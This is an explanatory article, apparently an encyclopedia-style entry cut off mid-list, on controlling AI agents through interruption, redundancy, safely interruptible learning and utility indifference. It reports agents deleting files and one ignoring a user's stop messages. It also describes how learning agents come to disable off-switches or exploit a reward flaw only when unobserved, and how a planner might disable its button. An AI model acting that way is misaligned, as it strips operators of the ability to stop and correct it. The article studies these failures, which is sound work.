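# Interruptibility and redundancy as ways to control AI agents

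## Interruption, redundancy and the single-pass planner

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on someone's behalf. It runs code, edits files, sends messages or buys things, while a chatbot only writes replies. Most agents today consist of a large language model with access to software tools. Because agents act, their mistakes can do damage before anyone has read their output, so the people who build and use them want ways to control them. Two such ideas come from ordinary engineering. Interruptibility means that someone or something can stop the agent partway through its work. Redundancy means working out the same answer several times and comparing the results. It is not obvious that either one makes an agent easier to control than an agent that simply makes a plan and carries it out, partly because the two serve different purposes.

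Suppose a company asks an agent to delete duplicates and abandoned drafts from a shared store of 100,000 files and leave everything else alone. The company could build that agent in at least three ways.

### Planning once

The simplest design is a single-pass planner, an agent that makes a plan once and executes it without recomputing it or pausing for a check. For example, it reads a folder listing, lists everything to delete, and then deletes it all. Whether those deletions are correct depends on what the agent believed at the start. If a folder called "old contracts" is really a shortcut to the live contracts, the agent has no step between planning and deletion at which it would discover this.

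Real agents fall on a scale between planning everything and planning one step at a time. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ends of this scale, using tasks such as finding a coin in a grid of nine rooms whose connections the agent could not see. "Aggressive" agents filled each gap in their knowledge with an assumption, planned all the way to the goal and replanned only when the environment rejected an action. "Conservative" agents planned only as far as they had observed. Both solved a similar share of the problems, but the aggressive agents attempted more actions that failed in most of the comparisons. With accurate statistics about the layout of the rooms to base their assumptions on, the aggressive agents needed around 40 percent fewer calls to the model than the conservative agents, but only modestly fewer without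 them.

An agent that tried to walk through a wall in those rooms got an error message, which prompted a new plan. But deleting the wrong file from a file store produces no error, because the command succeeds. An agent that replans only after a rejection would therefore behave like a pure single-pass planner when it makes the mistakes the company most wants to avoid.

In September 2026 a developer reported an accident much like the one with the shortcut. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, an agent repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data had to rebuild a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted the live files they pointed to. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands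 on your machine’* cites a Reddit post that has since disappeared, in which the developer said that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. Someone watching the screen who took ten seconds to understand what was happening would have lost about 4,700 files.

### Adding an interrupt trigger

The company could instead give its agent an interrupt trigger, a signal or condition that makes the agent pause and then stop, hand over or reconsider. A person can send the signal by pressing a button or typing a message. The trigger can also be a rule within the agent that halts it, for example, before it deletes more than fifty files at once or whenever a path leads outside the store.

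Human interruption and stopping conditions inside the agent protect against different things. A person may know something the agent has no access to, such as a lawsuit that began that morning, but has to be watching and react quickly. A condition inside the agent can trigger in milliseconds, but only in circumstances that its designer foresaw or that the agent itself treats as doubtful. These conditions also have to be calibrated. Anthropic describes this as a balance between pausing too often, which gives up most of the autonomy that makes an agent useful, and pausing too rarely, which risks misreading what the user wanted.

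Both sorts of interruption are common in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on large samples of Claude Code sessions. New users interrupted about 5 percent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

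People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). When the agent stopped itself, it was mostly to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent). Only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval before acting. The company's language model sorted the cases into these categories, so the exact shares may be inaccurate. Still, most of the agent's own stops look like requests for help with the work, so a high rate of them is weak evidence that an agent will stop before doing harm.

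The location of the trigger also matters. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it set off compaction, which condenses an agent's working text when it grows too long, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Over about three minutes Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*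 that she called it a "rookie mistake".

Yue had two triggers, and both failed. The first was a condition written in the agent's working text, so it lasted only as long as that text did. The second was her stop messages, which arrived in the same conversation as everything else and had no special power over the program running the commands. A stop mechanism outside the agent, in the software that executes its commands, avoids both weaknesses because it does not depend on the agent remembering or following an instruction.

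An agent's interruption policy determines what it does after a trigger fires, such as stopping, pausing or redirecting the task. If the file-store agent stops outright, the job ends and the remaining files stay where they are. That is usually harmless, but an agent that stops after moving a folder and before updating the links to it leaves those links broken. A good policy may therefore have it finish the current move and reach a safe state before stopping. Pausing keeps the plan and the progress so that work can resume. Redirecting changes the task while the agent keeps working, for example by telling it to leave the legal department's folders alone.

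Undoing an agent's actions is harder than interrupting them, since it depends on preparations made beforehand. For example, an agent can restore files it removed if it keeps them in a holding folder for thirty days instead of erasing them. In the stock-options case, SC Media UK reports that the agent also damaged the project's Git repository, the record of earlier versions that should have made undoing possible, and the file history could not be recovered. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires that the people in charge be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and also to override or reverse its output.

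### Computing each decision three times

The third design uses redundancy, which means computing the same decision more than once, with copies or different systems, so that the other results can expose or outvote a single failure. For each file, three computations determine whether to delete or keep it, and the agent follows the majority. The third computation lets the agent carry on after a disagreement, because two alone would reveal the disagreement but not which result was wrong.

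The arithmetic goes back to early computer hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked it out for machines in space and military use, where nobody could make repairs during operation. Let e be the probability that one computation gets a given file wrong, and suppose that the three err independently. The majority is wrong in two cases:

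- Exactly two computations are wrong. There are three ways to choose the pair, and each has probability e²(1 − e), which makes 3e²(1 − e) in all.
- All three are wrong, which has probability e³.

Adding the two gives 3e² − 3e³ + e³, so the majority fails with probability

3e² − 2e³.

If each computation is wrong one time in a hundred, e = 0.01 and the result is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298. Across 100,000 files, a single computation would make about 1,000 wrong decisions, and the majority vote would make about 30.

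| Error rate of one computation | Error rate of the majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |

The benefit shrinks quickly as the parts' error rate rises. At a rate of one half, voting achieves nothing, and above that it does harm because the majority is usually wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy can greatly improve an already reliable system but is of little use for an unreliable one.

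The 1962 paper recommended voting on small parts, and the same reasoning applies to an agent's plans. Suppose part of the tidying job involves 100 decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A plan covering all of them is entirely right only about 37 percent of the time. If the agent draws up three such plans and needs at least two to be entirely right, its chances fall to about 30 percent. If it instead takes a majority vote among the three plans on each decision, all 100 come out right about 97 percent of the time. The paper gives a similar example in hardware, where a computer with a 37 percent chance of completing its mission reached 95 percent when its designers split it into 60 modules and triplicated each one. That figure assumes that the circuits counting the votes never fail. With slightly imperfect voting circuits, the same result took 67 modules and a machine about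 3.2 times the original size.

All of this depends on the errors being independent, because multiplying e by e is correct only if an error in one computation doesn't make an error in the others more likely. If a single cause makes all three wrong about the same file, the vote doesn't catch the error, and the failure rate can be as high as e.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several redundant parts fail together. It is why redundancy among copies of one system differs from redundancy among different systems. The Space Shuttle had some of each. Jenkins's *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* describes how four identical computers ran the same software in step during ascent and re-entry, and if one disagreed, the majority voted it out. Voting dealt well with a broken computer but could not protect against a programming error, which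 all four would share. NASA estimated that testing every branch of the primary software would take 10,000 years. A history from the NASA Office of Logic Design attributes the renewed consideration of a backup to such "generic" errors and to worry about the primary system's complexity.

The backup was a fifth computer with much simpler software. NASA hired a different contractor to write it from separate requirements and with different development tools, though both teams used the same programming language. The difference between the two programs caused some trouble. About twenty minutes before the first Shuttle was due to launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the four primary computers, and NASA called off the attempt. An error in the primary set had let it start processing 40 milliseconds early.

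The file-store agent could run three copies of one language model and take a vote. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the runs differ a little and the vote can remove occasional random errors. It helps much less with errors the model makes consistently. If the model mistakes shortcuts for folders, all three runs will probably agree to delete the live contracts. Models from three different companies are more likely to disagree, but they learn from much of the same public text, and researchers have had to measure how often they fail together.

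### Reliability and control

Lyons and Vanderkulk defined reliability as the probability that a system will not fail under specified conditions. An agent's reliability is how rarely it does something its designers did not intend. Control is the operators' power to stop or change what an agent does, whatever the agent has computed. Voting improves reliability but does not change how much control the operators have.

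Suppose the company's lawyers hear of a lawsuit at noon and want all deletions to stop. Under their original instructions, the three computations still agree that the old drafts are worthless, so the agent keeps deleting them, with a very low error rate. Voting can even prevent a stop, because if the message reaches only one of the three computations, the other two outvote it. The Shuttle's designers separated voting from shutdown. According to Jenkins, the computers could outvote a faulty one, but only the crew could switch a computer off.

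A stop button, by contrast, can give control but does not reduce the error rate, which stays at one file in a hundred until somebody presses it. It gives control only if there is time to send the signal and the signal gets through, which Yue's did not. Someone with a working button and 103 seconds to notice the problem has only limited control over the agent.

Researchers disagree about which methods of controlling AI agents to rely on. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong proposed designing learning agents for safe interruptibility, so that they learn neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions. Others want to interrupt a model's reasoning midway and still get a usable answer, or to replace one agent or computation with several. Still others think an agent's goals matter more, since an agent with the wrong goals may have reason to get around its stop button. The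 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described Orseau and Armstrong's work as an attempt at one piece of corrigibility, the broader property of helping operators correct or replace the agent. The points in dispute are whether agents leave their interruption triggers alone, whether redundant agents fail independently, what drawbacks each design has, and what interruption and redundancy achieve together.

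## Training agents that learn nothing from being interrupted

A stop button that works perfectly can still cause problems later if the agent is still learning while it operates. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn the most reward over time. Interruptions usually reduce its reward, so an agent that people interrupt often may learn to avoid the situations where they do so, or to disable the button.

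*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying boxes in, because the owners care more about the outdoor work. But it rains half the time, and when it rains someone shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the owners set the rewards to favor the outdoor work.

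Armstrong had earlier suggested correcting for interruptions by giving the agent a compensating reward for each one. The owners could also delete the interrupted episodes from the robot's training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warned that this is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if people always interrupt an agent when it reaches a certain place, deleting those episodes makes that place look unreachable in the remaining data.

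### Interruption as a change of policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. The 2016 paper proposed interrupting an agent by temporarily replacing its policy while leaving its task unchanged. When it rains, the robot walks indoors under its own power, following a policy that someone else has imposed. The learning algorithm processes this as if the robot had chosen to go inside. The record contains an unusual action, but no new event in which the world took the robot's reward away. This matters because some algorithms can learn which actions are best even from a record full of bad ones.

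Orseau and Armstrong defined an interruption scheme with three parts:

- The initiation function, I, takes the agent's history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt. It might return 1 when an operator sends a signal by remote control, or when the robot is on the verge of a cliff.
- The probability bound, θ (theta), limits how reliably the agent responds. At each step, the actual chance of an interruption is θ × I.
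- The interruption policy then takes over, for example by making the agent step back from the cliff or stop all motion.

The interruption operator combines these with the agent's own policy, which the paper calls the base policy. The probability that the agent takes a given action becomes

θI × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the base policy).

Suppose it is raining, I is 1 and θ is 0.9. The interruption policy always sends the robot indoors, and the robot's base policy would send it indoors one time in ten, so the robot goes indoors with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Both I and θ are part of the agent, and they affect how likely it is to comply once someone has pressed the button, not how likely someone is to press it.

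Asymptotic safe interruptibility is a condition on what an agent learns while it is being interrupted. It concerns the gap between the reward the agent's base policy would collect from a given moment if nobody interrupted it again and the reward the best possible policy would collect from the same point. A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and this gap shrinks to zero. The strong version requires the gap itself to vanish, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does, which allows occasional lapses. Interruptions may therefore bias the agent early on, as long as it eventually behaves as if it will never be interrupted again.

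### An example with two states

The paper gives a small example of an agent that fails this condition. The environment has two states and two actions, a and b. In the first state, a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is. In the second state, a gives 1 and b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in the second state and force the agent to take b. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed.

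Without interruptions, the best policy is to take action a every time. It earns 1 at every step, for a total discounted value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Now let θ be 0.5. The same policy earns 1 on the first step. On the second step it earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, which is 0.5 on average and 0.25 after discounting. Even with no interruptions after that, the remaining steps add only 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, so the total is at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75.

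An agent that takes b forever earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Since 1.8 is more than 1.75, an agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will stay in the first state and never go where people interrupt it. If the interruptions then stopped permanently, it would still earn 1.8 when it could earn 2. That gap of 0.2 never closes, so the policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

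The policy of always taking action a is safely interruptible, but its value under interruptions falls to 1.5 or less as θ approaches 1. Safe interruptibility requires the agent to keep taking actions that lead to interruptions, even when it could get more reward by avoiding them.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step they move the entry for the action just taken towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in how they work out the second part:

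- Q-learning's target is reward + discount × (the highest Q in the next state).
- Sarsa's target is reward + discount × (the Q of the action the agent really takes in the next state).

Suppose the table already contains the correct values for the two-state task without interruptions. In the second state, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1 (nothing now, then half of 2). The agent takes a in the first state, receives 1 and arrives in the second state, where an interruption forces it to take b. Q-learning's target for a in the first state is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The interruption doesn't change this target, because the formula uses the value of the best available action whether or not the agent took it. Q-learning uses the forced action only to improve its estimate of b's value in the second state.

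Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions happen half the time, its estimate for taking a in the first state drifts towards the average of 2 and 1.5, which is 1.75. In the same table, taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent therefore learns to avoid interruptions by switching to b, although nobody designed it to avoid them, and the estimate for b then settles at 1.8.

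Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of whatever policy it is following, including any interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to how Sarsa computes its target. Their "Safe Sarsa" uses an action drawn from the agent's own base policy, even if an interruption forced a different one. In the example, it would nearly always draw action a, and the target would again be 2.

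They proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the strong version of the definition and that ordinary Sarsa fails the weak one. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, that rewards are bounded, and that learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often.

### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

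While the agent learns, θ has to stay below 1 because the agent must keep trying every action. If an interruption forced b every time the agent entered the second state, the agent would never take action a there and could never learn that it gives a reward of 1. Q-learning can ignore a forced action when it computes a target, but the agent still can't learn the value of an action it has never tried.

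The agent therefore has to ignore some interruptions, and the chance of ignoring one must not shrink too fast. In one schedule that works, an agent that has visited a state n times picks a random action there with probability 1/√n, and θ is 1 − 1/√n. (The general version multiplies both 1/√n terms by constants.) The chance of a random action that no interruption overrides is then at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never stops taking such actions. If the chance shrank like 1/n² instead, the sum would be finite and such actions would eventually stop.

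| Visits to a state | Chance of ignoring a stop signal at each step |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The paper's other schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/log t, where t is the total number of steps. The chance of ignoring the signal then falls to 10 percent after about 22,000 steps, but takes around 10⁴³ steps to reach 1 percent.

The agent makes a new random draw at each step to decide whether to obey the button, so an operator who holds it down will seldom wait more than a few steps. That delay is fine for a robot that sorts boxes, but a robot at the edge of a cliff may fall if it ignores the button for even one step.

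Operators can avoid the problem by stopping the learning. They can train the agent without interruptions until it finds the best policy, freeze that policy, and set θ to 1, because the best policy is safely interruptible for any θ. The theorems apply to agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

### An ideal agent

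Q-learning and Sarsa with lookup tables suit only small, well-behaved worlds. Some people worry that far more capable agents might resist being shut down because shutdown would lower their expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong offered a counterexample. They first considered AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment it might be in, but rejected it because, without extra exploration, it does not reliably approach the best behaviour even when nobody interrupts it.

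They turned instead to an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter had designed in 2011. This agent has a numbered list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could describe. It assumes it is in the first one that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. When an observation contradicts the assumption, it moves down the list. It also occasionally acts at random, in bursts that slowly get longer, to expose wrong assumptions that its normal behaviour would never test.

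Interruptions don't spoil this process, since a forced action still produces true observations about the environment, but they can cut the random bursts short. Orseau and Armstrong therefore made the bursts more frequent, which let θ rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With the original design, θ would have had to rise even more slowly. They proved that the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every deterministic computable environment.

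Nobody can build this agent, because its calculations are uncomputable, and the proof doesn't cover environments with randomness. The proof still refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist being switched off. The agent doesn't interfere with interruptions because it always plans as though it will be able to carry out its own choices. There is a separate dispute over whether this tells us anything about agents that foresee a shutdown and plan around it.

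### Several agents learning at once

The guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns that tailgating brings a small penalty but prevents the braking that slows both cars down. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it even when there is snow on the road.

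Installing a safely interruptible algorithm in each car does not solve this, because Bob's car still learns from interruptions to Adam's car, which it treats as part of the traffic.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a different standard, dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two conditions. First, there must be a schedule on which θ rises to 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often. Second, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, how the estimates change next must not depend on θ. The definition doesn't mention a best policy because one agent's best policy depends on what the others do.

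Whether a group of Q-learning agents meets this standard depends on what each agent can see. In one simple game, two agents each pick 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the first agent sees only its own actions, it learns that picking 0 rarely brings a reward. How rarely depends on how often the second agent is interrupted, so agents of this kind fail the standard. If the first agent sees both actions, it learns that picking 0 brings a reward of 1 when the second agent picks 0 and nothing when the second agent picks 1. Both facts are true with or without interruptions, so agents of this kind meet the standard.

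Tracking every agent's actions takes far more computation, however. With ten agents and four possible actions each, there are over a million joint actions to evaluate in every state, against four for an agent that tracks only its own. The paper's less demanding solution is to signal every agent whenever an interruption has affected any of them, and have them all discard that step. Discarding these steps does not bias learning in this model, although Orseau and Armstrong had warned about similar deletion, because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens next. Deletion therefore removes good and bad outcomes in equal proportion. If people interrupted because of how a step turned out, the bias would return. The standard also covers only what agents learn from interruptions, not how to get a stop signal to every member of a group of replicas.

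### Tests in small simulated worlds

In an early experiment, Richard Möhn trained agents to balance a pole on a simulated cart and interrupted them whenever the cart moved too far to the right. With both Sarsa and Q-learning, the cart's average position was further left when the agent was interrupted, but the results were so unstable that Möhn drew no firm conclusion. Each interruption ended the episode instead of switching the agent to another policy, so the experiment did not test the 2016 scheme.

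*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a better-known test. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. It must pass through a square that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables this interruption. The researchers trained two neural-network agents for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to make the detour and press the button. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions and did not press the button.

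Rainbow did so only after the researchers changed its code to record the action actually carried out, rather than the one Rainbow had proposed, when an interruption overrode its choice. If the code recorded the proposed action, the data would show Rainbow trying to move towards the goal and getting stuck half the time, and Rainbow would again treat the interruption as part of its environment. An engineer could therefore lose the safety property by recording the wrong action.

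The gridworld researchers attributed the difference between the two agents to off-policy and on-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this division does not predict which algorithms adapt to interruptions. The paper studies any situation in which the action carried out can differ from the one the agent chose, and distinguishes two ways to apply Sarsa to it. "Virtual" Sarsa computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was carried out. Both are on-policy, but only virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

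They tested these algorithms, along with evolution strategies, on a version of the off-switch grid. They also used a second grid in which the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random, making the goal harder to reach. Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and shift towards those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
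|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well on both grids. Drunkenness and an operator's interruption both replace the action the agent chose, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other. The designer can make the agent treat them differently by choosing which actions to record. If the agent's data contain the move it intended while drunk, Q-learning will treat the random stumbling as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky.

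A third test in the same paper shows why a designer might want an agent to learn nothing from interruptions. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward either way. Without the exploit, it earns 0 points in simulation and 2 for real. The exploit adds one point in both cases. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3 points.

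Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where no one intervened, and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward were arguably the best ones to have, because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

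### What the guarantee depends on

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator has designed a correct reward function. If so, the agent can learn nothing about the task from an interruption that it couldn't learn from the reward, and it loses nothing by not learning from interruptions. Their own example doesn't fit this assumption well, because people presumably carry the robot in to protect it from rain damage, which the reward doesn't take into account. A robot that learned to stay in when it rained and go out when it was dry would suit its owners better than one that went out in every storm and had to be carried back. When the reward is wrong, interruptions are some of the best evidence of what is wrong with it, but a safely interruptible agent is designed not to learn from them.

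The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it does not bound how strongly interruptions may bias the agent in its first week or year. It requires the agent to keep exploring in every state, including the dangerous ones the interruptions were meant to keep it out of. Langlois and Everitt add that the usual practice of mixing in random actions does not ensure enough exploration when something else can override the agent's choices.

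According to Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, the 2016 approach also requires that the agent's description of the world leave out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals. This is easy to arrange in a table with two states, but much harder for a robot whose camera can see a person walking over to the shutdown button.

### Language-model agents

No one appears to have applied the 2016 result to agents built on language models. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists it among earlier proposals for making agents accept shutdown, but its experiments use another method. An agent gets less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose randomly between longer and shorter runs while still doing well in whichever it picks. A language model trained this way on multiple-choice descriptions of small grids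 scored 0.96 out of 1 for randomness between the two lengths and the maximum for usefulness. Hudson tried a different idea on language models, but only by changing their prompts, without training them.

The 2016 result concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. Two other recent papers also deal with interruption but don't examine that learning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" for web-browsing agents that can cope when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request halfway through. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven current models stop when told to. They failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the type of task.

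The transfer would be technically difficult. When developers train language models on rewards, they usually use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't keep a table of values from which interruptions could be left out. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safe. Leike and colleagues classed ordinary policy gradient as not safely interruptible, though they thought a simple modification might sometimes be enough.

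Most interruptions of language-model agents also don't fit the theory. The 2016 scheme depends on keeping interruptions out of the agent's observations, but Summer Yue's stop messages, for example, reached OpenClaw as observations. A stop mechanism outside the agent fits better, because it can replace the agent's next action with a halt.

Developers who later trained a model on those sessions would still have to decide how to score the interrupted ones. Counting them as failures would recreate the warehouse robot's problem. Dropping them would work only if people interrupted for reasons unrelated to how the work was going, but Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that people often interrupted because of how it was going. Many of those interruptions also contained corrections that a developer would probably want the model to learn from.

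## Whether an agent that plans ahead will leave its stop trigger alone

The agents in the last section learned from interruptions that had already happened. An agent that plans ahead can foresee an interruption and act before it comes. Suppose the file-store agent knows that its operators have a stop button, and it has the permissions to disable it. If it ranks plans only by how tidy the store ends up, it will rank disabling the button and then tidying above tidying alone, as long as there is some chance that somebody would press the button before the job ends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes this reasoning as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent can reach this conclusion without any fear of being switched off, because being stopped early would leave the store less tidy.

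On this view, how well a stop trigger works depends on the agent's reasons for leaving it alone. Simple systems don't need such reasons. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that doesn't know anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it anyway. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about the trigger and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants, or at least on what it acts as though it wants. Putting the stop mechanism outside the agent makes interference harder, but an agent that can talk to its operators might still persuade them not to use it.

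### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to design goals that would give an agent no reason to interfere. They assumed that the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number. They wanted a utility function that met five requirements:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
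- It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to.
- It builds other agents or subsystems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down on request works only if the reward is neither too small nor too large. Suppose finishing the tidying is worth 10 points, there is a 50 percent chance that the operators will press the button, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the button. If the reward for shutting down is 6, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 points, while disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. If the reward is 12, leaving the button alone is worth 11 points, but the agent can get 12 by pressing it. Only a reward between 8 and 10 avoids both problems, and this range shrinks as the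 agent loses fewer points for disabling the button. Soares and colleagues add that if the reward is too large and the agent can't reach the button, it might deliberately do harm to make its operators press it.

A fixed reward also goes out of date. If the agent discovers that finishing the job is worth 30 points, a reward of 9 is then far too small.

Utility indifference deals with this by adjusting the reward as the agent's prospects change. The idea comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that cares about surviving has a reason to take control of the explosives or the guard, so Armstrong considered how to make it indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a correction whenever someone presses the button, equal to

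(the value it would expect if nobody pressed the button) − (the value it would expect from shutting down).

If the tidying is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth nothing, the correction is 10. If the tidying is worth 30, the correction is 30. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will shut down when someone does, and that it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody ever would. Q-learning's indifference to interruptions has a similar effect but comes from the learning rule.

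An agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown also has no reason to prepare for it. Suppose the file-store agent writes helper programs to go through the folders, and making them obey the stop button would take one extra second. The agent won't spend that second, even if the helpers would keep deleting files after a shutdown. Those deletions make shutting down worth less to the agent, but the correction grows by the same amount. The agent therefore violates the fourth requirement, however much damage the helpers do.

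Utility indifference can also reward an agent for what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction raises the value of a shutdown to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 points either way, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost.

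Later researchers fixed some of these problems. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a variant called causal indifference, which calculates the agent's utility as though someone had set the instruction from outside, regardless of the agent's earlier actions. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building helpers that ignore them. However, it gives the agent no reason to keep its operators properly informed, and operators who don't know what is going wrong may never press the button.

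Carey and Everitt define a controllable agent by three conditions: it obeys shutdown requests, it ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and shutting it down does no harm on balance. Without the third condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a sensible operator would never switch it off. They proved that an agent meeting all three conditions does its user no harm on average. They reported that no earlier algorithm made an agent accept correction in every plausible toy example. Their own algorithm depends on designers finding workable approximations of ideas such as human vigilance.

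### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues showed that particular utility functions fail. Thornley asked which agents in general will interfere with a shutdown button. At a given moment, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These choices affect only the chance of a press. The first theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions, where a prospect is a set of possible futures with a probability for each:

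- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, judging an action by what it predicts will follow.
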